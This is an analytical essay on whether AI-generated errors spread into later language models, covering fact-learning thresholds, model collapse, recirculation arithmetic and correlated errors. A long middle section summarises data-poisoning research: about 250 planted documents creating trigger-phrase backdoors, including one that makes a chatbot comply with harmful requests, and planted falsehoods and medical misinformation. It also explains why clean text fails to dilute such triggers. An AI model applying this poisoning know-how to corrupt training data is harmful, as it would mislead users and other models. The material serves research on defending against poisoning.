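A fact that appears with frequency *f* reduces the average error by an amount proportional to *f* for each bit spent on it. The same bit could instead improve the model's predictions of ordinary web text, with its grammar, common phrases and well-known facts. In a small model, that is the better use, so rare facts get no storage. As the capacity *M* grows, further improvements on ordinary text become smaller, and eventually storing the rare fact reduces the error more. If the error on web text falls with capacity as a power law with exponent *α*, the minimum frequency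 for learning a fact is

*f*(threshold) ∝ 1/*M*^(*α* + 1)

The invented biographies were equally common and equally easy to learn, so they crossed the threshold together and recall jumped. Facts on the real web vary in how common they are and how easy they are to learn, so a model's overall knowledge should grow more smoothly, even if each fact has its own threshold.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe a related process during training in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They repeatedly withheld a rare task from simplified models for 1,280 training steps and then presented it again. Small models learned some of the task each time but lost it as training on common tasks changed the same parameters. Larger models kept more between appearances and built on it, because they had already learned the common tasks well and further training on those tasks changed their parameters only slightly.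 The team found the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

Rare material is also hard to learn in continued pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models learned little or nothing about people, places and other entities that were rare in the original training text. For several of these entities, none of the tested models ever learned the new information.

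Even if an article with a false date passes every filter, the sceptic can argue that its one sentence may be too rare for the model to store. This rarity protects only against inherited errors, however. An equally rare correct statement is lost too, and the model may then generate a new error instead of indicating that it lacks the information.

### Larger models learn rarer truths and rarer falsehoods

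This defence weakens as models grow. To measure how fast, Gu and colleagues trained models on biographies that appeared at a wide range of frequencies. The threshold frequency for learning them fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 their theory predicted. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The researchers found a similar pattern in existing models. For questions about people, places and works with Wikipedia pages, they used page views to estimate how often the web mentions each subject. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy at lower levels of popularity than smaller models did.

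Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. Reference quality rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of literature on a topic, which together explained 60% of the variation in quality among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. On a quality score from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.22 in the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in literature added about 0.08 across the model families.

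It is uncertain how close the largest models are to learning a single web page. The 70-million-parameter model began to recall biographies when they made up 30% of its training data, with each appearing about once in 107 million tokens. In FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 140,000 appearances. If the power law held down to one appearance, a model would need about two trillion parameters to learn the page, or nearly ten trillion if the exponent were 1 instead of 1.152. This extrapolation is too long to settle the question, especially because the study's 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 2 billion tokens.

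Two studies also provide evidence against a fixed minimum number of repetitions. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models could answer questions about during pretraining. The models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. *LMEnt* used a lenient test, counting a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that models memorised more efficiently as training progressed. Rarer sequences, which tended to appear later, needed fewer presentations, and the largest model in one experiment learned some new sequences after one presentation. These models were small, with at most 57 million parameters, but the result suggests that an error appearing late in training could need fewer repetitions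 than one appearing early.

Repetition can also carry a statement over the threshold, particularly in a compact form. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies mixed with web text. They then added short entries that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation, without increasing the total share of biographical text. Entries amounting to 10% of the length of the original biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned, and entries amounting to 30% raised it twentyfold. A model may therefore learn a false date more easily from many short lists, fact boxes or question-and-answer pages than from a few long articles.

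The threshold depends on frequency, not truth, so a larger model can learn rare errors as well as rare facts. This hardly matters for the battle, because a model large enough to learn from the 20 false pages has also learned from the 10,000 correct ones and should still assign the wrong date a probability of only about 0.2%. For the small-town bridge, a small model may have no date, while a model large enough to learn from the only page about it learns that page's date, 1894.

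## Whether errors build up over successive generations of models

A model that has learned the wrong date for the small-town bridge, 1894, can repeat it in new articles, and the error may then appear more often in the next model's training data. Over many generations, an error that started on one page could become the usual answer. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on model collapse. Its early results were alarming, but researchers then disagreed about how realistic they were.

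### The original finding

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether errors build up over generations of models. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of each passage, and these continuations became the next model's training text. The researchers repeated this for nine generations.

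They measured each model's *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Over the generations trained only on model output, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

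Much of the damage comes from sampling. If a statement makes up a share *q* of a model's output and the next training set contains *M* statements, it appears *qM* times on average. When that average is one, the statement has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the next model cannot learn it from that text. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material *early collapse*. In *late collapse*, the output narrows until it hardly resembles the original.

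Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words in a series of simple models that predict each word mainly from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one learned from the same amount of its predecessor's output. After twelve generations, four fifths of the rare words were gone. Replacing 10% of each training set with fresh human text preserved about half of the rare words, and replacing 30% preserved three quarters. A calculation that assumed only random sampling predicted all these results to within three percentage points. Sampling removes rare falsehoods as readily as rare truths, so it does not by itself make a false date more common.

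Complete collapse would also take an extremely long time, though rare facts would disappear much sooner. In the simplest version of the theory, the expected number of generations before only one possible output remains is proportional to the amount of training data times its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

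### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each generation's output replaced the text before it. Critics object that older text stays on the web after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old text and keeping it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

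The accumulating models also had more training text, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, the team trained models on a set that grew just as fast but contained only model output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

Suppose, as a simple case, that each model estimates one number. The first model estimates it from real data with an expected squared error of *v*. It then generates a batch of data centred on its estimate, and the sampling error of that batch is again *v*.

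If the new batch replaces the old data, each generation adds another *v*, and after *n* generations the error is *n* × *v*. It grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total. It therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/*n* of its sampling error, which adds *v*/*n*² to the squared error:

*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *v* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 *v*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same limit holds for a large family of standard statistical models when datasets are large. Language models are not in that family, so the evidence for them is experimental.

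The bound also depends on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel. If every model erred by the same amount in the same direction, the shifts would add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit. The sum grows slowly, though, and is only about 4 after 100 generations.

The theoretical paper *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* seems to point the other way, since it proves that mixing a steadily shrinking share of real data into each generation fails in the long run. The difference is probably that accumulation also keeps the output of the earliest models, which is still close to the real data.

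### What the dispute turns on

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. Normally a model's error keeps falling as its training set grows. They prove, again for regression, that this improvement can stop when as little as 1% of the data comes from a model whose output differs systematically from reality.

With very large training sets, the fitted model ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the real pattern to the AI-generated one, where *p* is the AI share of the training data. The extra squared error is therefore about *p*² times the error from training on AI data alone, or one sixteenth at a 25% share and one ten-thousandth at 1%. The result is correct, but it is somewhat less alarming than the word "collapse" suggests, because the permanent error at a 1% share may be tiny.

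Both sides' theorems can be true, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data can still remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues trace much of the dispute to such differences in definition. In their example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

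The rest of the dispute is about which assumptions are realistic, especially whether old data survive and how much human text future training sets will contain. Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral on these points, since Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study. But they conceded in 2025 that they knew of no work connecting accumulation to any measure other than average error, which is an important gap for the question of recirculated falsehoods.

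Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues write in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that empirical work on the existence and severity of collapse in large models is fragmented, partly because researchers measure collapse in different ways.

### Experiments that track facts

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* that models trained repeatedly on AI output could lose factual accuracy while their writing stayed fluent. Average measures of text quality might therefore miss this loss.

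Le tested facts more directly by inventing 2,000 people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities. The human-written part of the training text mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times and the 1,000 least prominent about once each. Ten generations of OPT-125m then trained on mixtures of this text and their predecessors' output.

With 30% human text, the later models named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% when all the text was human. Accuracy on the 200 most prominent people barely declined. This fits the dilution argument, which predicts that accuracy will hold up for well-documented facts and fall for obscure ones. However, part of the overall drop occurred simply because each training set stayed the same size, so the models with 30% human text saw far fewer correct statements.

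The result depended on where each model's training started. Those models each restarted from the original OPT-125m. When each model instead continued from its predecessor's parameters, accuracy with 30% human text reached 65%, because facts accumulated over the generations. Outdated facts also persisted. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, these models gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the models that restarted and at most 3% for models trained only on human text.

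### Models that learn from each other

Most of these experiments follow one line of models, but the web contains the output of many. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained one model on science questions, another on school maths problems, and both on the same collection of books. In each of 15 generations, the two models produced new text, which then went into both training sets.

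When half of the training data was newly generated, the models improved on each other's subjects without getting worse at their own. In a pair of OPT models with 350 million parameters, the science model's average prediction error on maths problems fell from 3.1 to 1.8. When all the data was generated, the maths model's error on its own subject rose from 1.8 to 2.2.

The models also grew more alike. When two Llama models exchanged text in this way, their answers to science questions rose in similarity from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the exchange, the similarity fell slightly. Vu and colleagues did not track false statements, but if published text can carry useful knowledge from one developer's model to another's, it can presumably also carry errors, such as a wrong date. A developer that excluded its own model's output would still be exposed to the output of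 other developers' models.

### Following one false fact

A simple calculation can show how these forces act on a single error. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *s* be the AI share of the training text about a fact, *e* the chance that a model freshly makes this particular error, and *m* the false share of the training text. Suppose that human text is always correct, and that a model repeats the error as often as it occurs in training. In the remaining cases it still makes the error with chance *e*, so its output is false at the rate

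*r* = *m* + *e*(1 − *m*)

For the next model, *m* is *s* times this rate. After many generations the false rate settles at

*r* = *e* / (1 − *s*(1 − *e*))

The table uses *e* = 2% and starts with a model trained only on human text.

| AI share of later training text | First model | Third model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 2.6% | 2.65% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 5.3% | 17% |

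In the long run, the inherited share of the wrong answers equals *s*. At an AI share of 25%, close to the measured share of web pages with AI text, the loop adds about 0.65 percentage points to an error rate of 2%. That fits the sceptic's claim that recirculation adds little to the errors models make anyway. At 90%, the loop multiplies the error rate by more than eight. The effect depends on the AI share of the text about the particular fact, which can be much higher than the share on the whole web.

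The same calculation works whether each model's text replaces the earlier text or adds to it. Suppose people write one batch of correct text about the fact and then stop, while every model adds a batch of the same size.

| Model | False rate if each batch replaces the last | False rate if all batches remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 2% |
| 10th | 18% | 5.7% |
| 100th | 87% | 9.9% |

By the 100th model, 99% of the accumulated text comes from AI, but much of it comes from early models that made few errors. Accumulation therefore greatly slows the spread of a shared error, but without new human text the false rate still rises slowly.

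### When a model gives only the majority answer

The calculation changes if a model always gives the most common answer in its training text, as chatbots tend to do at low temperature. While the false date makes up less than half of the text, the model repeats it only at the fresh error rate of 2%. Once the false date passes half, the model gives it every time, and the false share of the next training set equals *s*. Human text then restores the correct majority after one generation if *s* is below 50%, but the error becomes permanent if *s* is above 50%.

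In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related result for a program that sorts examples into two classes. The first training set is fully correct but may lack one rare example, in which case the program may label that example wrongly. After that, each new label for the example comes from the previous model with probability *α* and from the truth with probability 1 − *α*. The program cannot distinguish between the two sources, and it uses the more common label.

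The lead of wrong labels over correct ones is then a *random walk*, which goes up by one with probability *α* and down by one otherwise. If *α* is at most one half, the correct labels eventually catch up. If it is above one half, the wrong labels may stay ahead forever, and the standard formula for such walks gives this a probability of 2*α* − 1. That is 20% when models supply 60% of the labels and 80% when they supply 90%. This result shows how early luck can determine whether wrong labels stay ahead for a single obscure fact, which an average error does not show.

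Amin and colleagues also found learning methods that recover from any amount of contamination short of 100%. One method relies on examples that contradict the previous model, which must be true under the paper's assumptions. On the real web, a page that contradicts one chatbot may repeat another chatbot's mistake.

When a fact changes, a model that always gives the majority answer keeps giving the old one until enough people have written the new one. In a simulation by Le in which 5% of facts changed per generation, keeping a model 70% accurate required 12% fresh human text if the model repeated answers in proportion to their frequency, but 32% if it always gave the majority answer.

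### Why varied errors are less dangerous

The example so far assumes that every model makes the same mistake. Suppose instead that the 2% of fresh errors about the bridge are spread evenly over 20 wrong dates. With 90% AI text, the total false share of the answers would still reach 17%, but each wrong date would stay below 1%, while the correct date would make up 83%. A model that gave the most common answer would therefore give the correct date despite the copied errors.

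The correct date could be the most common answer even without a majority. If 99% of the text were AI-generated, about two thirds of the answers would be wrong, but each wrong date would make up only about 3% of answers, compared with 33% for the correct one. Errors that differ each time therefore do not add up to a new accepted answer. How often real models make the same mistakes is a separate empirical question.

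### What people and developers do with the output

People can weaken the loop by checking AI text before they publish it. If they corrected half of the wrong dates, the long-run false rate at an AI share of 90% would fall from 17% to 3.6%. The loop gets stronger when human writers copy from chatbots. If the AI share were 25% but half of the human writers took the date from a chatbot, the effective AI share would be 62.5%, and the false rate would rise from 2.65% to 5.2%.

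Le's theoretical model suggests why such copying might spread. People ask a chatbot whenever they gain more from that than from finding out for themselves, so fewer of them write independent text and later chatbots become less accurate. This continues until asking is no better than looking the fact up. If everyone values a correct answer at 1 and the effort of looking it up takes away 0.3, the chatbot's accuracy settles at 70%. In Le's model, easy ways to check an answer prevent this decline, but nobody has yet tested this with real users.

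Developers can also give human text more weight. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) studied statistical models that train in every round on fresh real data and their predecessor's output. Pooling the two without reweighting was never the best choice. With equal amounts of both, the real data should get about 62% of the weight. In the illustration, counting every human page nine times would turn an AI share of 90% into an effective 50% and cut the false rate from 17% to 3.9%. To do this, developers must be able to tell human text from AI text and find some human text about the fact.

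## What small-dose data poisoning shows about dilution

The calculations so far assume that a false statement's influence depends on its share of the text about a fact. Experiments on *data poisoning*, in which someone places documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour, seem to contradict this. In one of the largest experiments, 250 documents changed the behaviour of a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

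This result is the strongest experimental objection to the dilution argument, because a wrong date on a few hundred web pages is also a tiny share of a training corpus. Whether the result applies to a wrong date depends on what models learned from the planted documents and whether other text contradicted it.

### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus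 and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The documents taught the model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. The model was meant to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

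The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this 22-fold difference had almost no effect. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor at a similar point in training, after training on about the same number of planted documents.

A second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, showed the same pattern. The team varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier training.

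Gibberish and German are convenient for such research because they are easy to detect in a model right after pretraining. However, neither is a factual claim, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### Why clean text does not dilute a trigger

An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no amount of clean text shows the model what normally follows it. With an ordinary fact, other pages answer the same question and pull the model towards the correct answer. The effect of a planted statement therefore depends on whether it is *contested*, meaning that other training text gives a different answer in the same context.

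The table shows the difference for 250 planted documents when a corpus grows to 20 times its size. Its figures are invented and based on the assumption that the number of correct pages about a battle grows in proportion to the corpus.

| | Smaller corpus | Corpus 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages about the battle | 500 | 10,000 |
| Planted share of text about the battle | 33% | 2.4% |
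| Clean pages with the trigger phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Planted share of text with the trigger phrase | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, the planted documents become a smaller share of the corpus, but they are still the only text that contains the trigger phrase. The extra clean pages therefore do not reduce their share of the text containing that phrase.

In another experiment that supports this explanation, the team trained an existing chatbot model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The training data also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. These refusals did not prevent the backdoor, because none of them showed the model what to do when the trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

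Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 600 examples. In each, a user called Michael asked for a bird and received a name that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. Afterwards, the model answered 8.1% of Michael's general questions as if it were living in the 19th century. When the team repeated the training with 20,000 added examples in which users with other names received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and remained low for other users.

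Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples work by contrast. In the planted examples, a question about birds and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to link the old-fashioned style to the bird questions, so the style rarely shows up in answers to other questions. The clean examples show that a question about birds alone doesn't call for that style, so the model links the style to the name, which can appear in a question on any subject. In a related experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the planted examples.

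These were short runs of extra training on small models, and the poisoning still required a minimum number of planted examples. But the runs show that calling all clean text "dilution" can be misleading, because only text that gives a different answer in the same context counteracts the planted text.

### Planted falsehoods without a trigger

Experiments that plant false claims without a trigger more closely resemble the recirculation of falsehoods, because correct text in the training data can contradict the claims. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. In one version, the planted text made false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa.

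The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary post-training. On new questions about the same comparisons, the poisoned chatbots gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one more often than unpoisoned chatbots did. In one reply, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot said that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The bias was consistent, and its strength did not clearly depend on model size.

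The paper also reports that a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger phrase survived post-training at a dose of only 0.001%. But Zhang and colleagues did not test false comparisons at doses below 0.1%.

Even 0.1% is a large dose for a single fact. It amounts to 100 million tokens, and the planted text covered 50 factual comparisons and 50 comparisons between products. An equal split would give each comparison about a million tokens, or 20,000 exchanges of 50 tokens each. Many web pages give the heights of Everest and Mont Blanc, but far fewer directly state which is taller. So although the planted text was only 0.1% of the corpus, it was probably most of the text that made these comparisons outright. If so, the result fits the view that a model repeats claims in proportion to how often they appear in the relevant text.

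A study of medical misinformation by Alber, Oermann and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is a harder test for the sceptic. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where Oermann works, misinformation that made up 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Like recirculated falsehoods, the false articles were written by AI, but the researchers had deliberately requested them.

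TechSpot reports that the team altered copies of The Pile, a widely used training corpus. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mention these topics. At the 0.001% dose, the false text made up about 0.02% of the text on these topics if it was spread over all 60. If it all concerned one topic of average size, it made up about 1.3% of the text on that topic. A model that reproduced these frequencies should therefore give at most about 1.3 percentage points more false answers.

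It is unclear whether the reported effect is larger than dilution allows. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers but doesn't specify whether that is 4.8% of the earlier rate or 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose but gives no rate for an unaltered model. If both figures come from the same test, a 4.8% relative increase means the rate rose by about 0.3 points from just under 7%, which is well within what dilution allows. An increase of 4.8 percentage points means it rose from a little over 2% to about 7%, which is more than dilution allows.

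At higher doses, the models in the study also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover. Counting the correct and false pages about those subjects would not have predicted this. The increase may have happened because the planted articles affected how the models wrote about medicine in general. If so, a fact-by-fact comparison might miss some of the harm from false text.

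### How many false statements it takes to change an answer

Repeated exposure to a falsehood can replace a well-known fact even without a trigger. In an experiment by Churina and colleagues, false answers became more common as the false share of the new training text rose. The models generally did not become less certain. False answers replaced correct ones, while the share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly stable, usually between 25% and 35%.

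The change was also abrupt, coming after a long stretch of training in which the model kept its original answer. Someone testing the model shortly before the switch could therefore conclude that the false text was having no effect. When all the new text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues kept the total amount of new text constant, so more false text meant less correct text. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share.

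Tian and Rizoiu came closer to separating them in the experiment that gave countries the wrong capitals. In a detailed version with two small models, the new training text kept 465 true statements about the capital of each of 11 countries and added either 500 or 1,000 false ones per country. Repeating the training three times gave 33 cases per model.

| False statements added | True statements kept | False share | Cases in which each model favoured the false capital |
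|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 52% | 18 of 33 |
| 1,000 | 465 | 68% | 33 of 33 |

Each model favoured the false capital in just over half of the cases when true and false statements were nearly equal in number, and in every case when false statements were a clear majority. A model that follows the majority of the relevant text would behave roughly this way. A fixed count of around 250 does not easily explain the results, because with 500 false statements the true capital was still favoured in 15 of the 33 cases.

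There are two reasons for caution. The false statements made up over a fifth of the tokens in the new training text at the lower dose and over a third at the higher one, a far larger share than any single error would have in a web corpus. Also, as in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the correct pages from the original pretraining did little to counteract the new false statements.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts and varied the number of documents for each. They then put 80 other false facts, which the model had not seen in training, in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how many training documents it takes to make a model believe a false fact.

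| Documents per training fact | Acted on the supplied false fact without citing the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 32% |

The paper's text gives 8% as the rate after training with one document per fact, but its results table lists it as the rate for the original model. The rate rose from 21% with one document per fact to 32% with 500.

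The experiment tests how readily a model accepts what its prompt contains. It does not test dilution, because the training text included no documents about the facts the researchers asked about, so the number of false pages on those facts never varied. A comparison model in the same study is closer to the case of ordinary inherited errors. Sutradhar and Roger trained it on 10,000 documents about one false fact to make it believe that fact through training alone. They did not look for the smallest number that would work, so this does not show that 250 would have been too few.

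### When the count matters and when the share matters

The balance used earlier for the battle example can explain why the number of documents matters in some experiments and their share in others. Let *F* be the number of false documents that give a certain answer in a certain context, *C* the number of correct documents in the same context, and *p* the probability that the model gives the false answer. One pass through the documents changes the score of the false answer by an amount proportional to

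*F* × (1 − *p*) − *C* × *p*

A trigger phrase has no correct documents, so *C* is zero and the change is always positive. The probability keeps rising towards 1, and the attack works if there are enough planted documents to raise it far enough before training ends. The size of the rest of the corpus has little effect. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text to learn the behaviour.

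For a contested fact, *C* is greater than zero, and *p* stops rising when the two terms are equal, at *p* = *F*/(*F* + *C*). More copies of the error raise this limit only if they increase the ratio of *F* to *C*. With 250 false documents and 10,000 correct ones, the probability of the false answer settles at 2.4%, however long training continues.

The formula simplifies by treating contexts as entirely separate, but what a model learns in one context also affects its output in others. For example, a model learns to continue with coherent text after an unfamiliar phrase. This carryover may be why 100 documents were too few to produce gibberish, and why the German backdoor faded when the planted documents stopped. The formula still identifies the share that matters, which is the false share of the text that answers the same question.

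The medical study's estimate, quoted by TechSpot, is that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This keeps the dose at 0.001% of the training tokens, which is 20 million tokens, or about 500 per article. If the effect instead depended on a fixed number of documents, as with the backdoors, far fewer articles might be enough. None of these experiments settles whether the share or the number of false documents matters for contested facts, because none kept the number of untriggered false documents fixed while greatly increasing the amount of correct text.

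The backdoor results also seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models learn nothing from statements below a threshold frequency, even after many repetitions. The planted documents appeared only about once per billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, less than a sixth as often as the biographies that a 70-million-parameter model failed to learn.

Model size explains much of this conflict. Under the power law that Gu and colleagues measured, a model 22 times larger can learn material about 35 times rarer. In the main backdoor experiment, training text grew in proportion to model size, so the same 250 documents were only 22 times rarer in the largest model's training text than in the smallest's. A fixed number of documents should therefore have remained learnable at every size. A rule such as "write gibberish after this phrase" also takes up far less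 capacity than the separate birth dates, employers and universities of hundreds of thousands of people.

This explanation is incomplete, because changing the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same size also made little difference. But it shows that a nearly constant count and a frequency threshold can both exist.

### How accidental errors differ from planted ones

The poisoning experiments show that text can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the training corpus. A false statement isn't necessarily harmless, then, just because it makes up only a millionth of the text. The dilution argument needs the narrower premise that plenty of correct text answers the same question. This is almost certainly true for the date of a famous battle, and nothing in the experiments suggests that 20 false pages could outweigh 10,000 correct ones.

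Poisoning experiments do not show that accidental errors accumulate in the same way. All the documents in an attack push the model towards one behaviour, while accidental errors about a fact may point in many directions. Krestnikov tested the effect of this variety in very small models trained on contradictory maths solutions. When the wrong solutions followed a single false rule for each type of problem, the models ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 47% of comparisons. When the wrong solutions followed ten different rules, the figure rose to 90%.

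Because the wrong solutions varied, they split probability between them, and usually none was as probable as the correct one. The variety did not make the models reject falsehood in general. The correct solution's share of the total probability fell from 48% to 39%, although Krestnikov attributes part of this drop to the way the measure works. An attacker avoids splitting the probability by repeating a single claim.

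An accidental error also rarely appears in hundreds of documents. The article with the wrong bridge date is only one page, and even 100 documents failed to produce a backdoor. The comparison is only suggestive, because learning a date and learning to write gibberish are different tasks, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents. Still, the experiments give no reason to think one page would usually be enough.

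The analogy is closer when many pages repeat the same error and no correct page uses the same words. Suppose a chatbot invents and names a medical syndrome. No accurate textbook mentions the name, so every page that repeats it describes the syndrome as real. The name then works much like a trigger phrase, although nobody intended it to. Correct pages about real syndromes would not contest the claim directly, and might even help a model associate the invented details with that name. A page debunking the syndrome would contest it, but somebody would first have to notice the error and write one.

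Larger training corpora don't protect against such errors. If five documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens mention the invented syndrome, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, would contain about 290 at the same rate. False pages about the battle would also multiply, but so would the correct ones, and the ratio would stay the same. The pages about the syndrome would pass 250 with no correct pages to counter them. Nobody has shown that 250 pages would make a large model treat the syndrome as real, but their small share of the corpus is no reason to rule this out.

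## Whether AI systems make the same mistakes or different ones

A wrong date can become the accepted answer if many pages repeat it, but not if the wrong dates vary from page to page. Suppose 100 pages give the correct opening date of a bridge and 1,000 AI-written pages give wrong ones. If every wrong page gives a different date, the correct date is still 100 times as common as any other, but if they all give the same date, that date is ten times as common as the correct one.

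*Correlated errors* are mistakes that many models or documents make in the same way, while *idiosyncratic errors* differ from one output to the next. Let *w* be the false share of the pages about a fact, and *m* the share of those false pages that give the most common wrong answer. That answer becomes more common than the correct one when

*w* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

If all the false pages agree, *m* is 1 and the error is more common than the correct answer once more than half of the pages are false. If the most common wrong answer appears on 5% of the false pages, it is more common than the correct answer only when more than 95% of all pages are false.

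Instead of *m*, researchers usually measure the *agreement rate*, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If both models draw on the same mix of wrong answers, *m* lies between this rate and its square root. An agreement rate of 60% would put *m* between 60% and 77%, so the error would overtake the correct answer at a false share of 56–63%.

### How many independent sources a thousand pages are worth

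Correlated errors also reduce the evidence that many sources provide together. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With *k* fully independent sources, the variance would be *v*/*k*. The two are equal when

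*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This *k* is the effective number of independent sources. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes among a language model's answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones.

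With 1,000 pages and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent pages is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3. More pages would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
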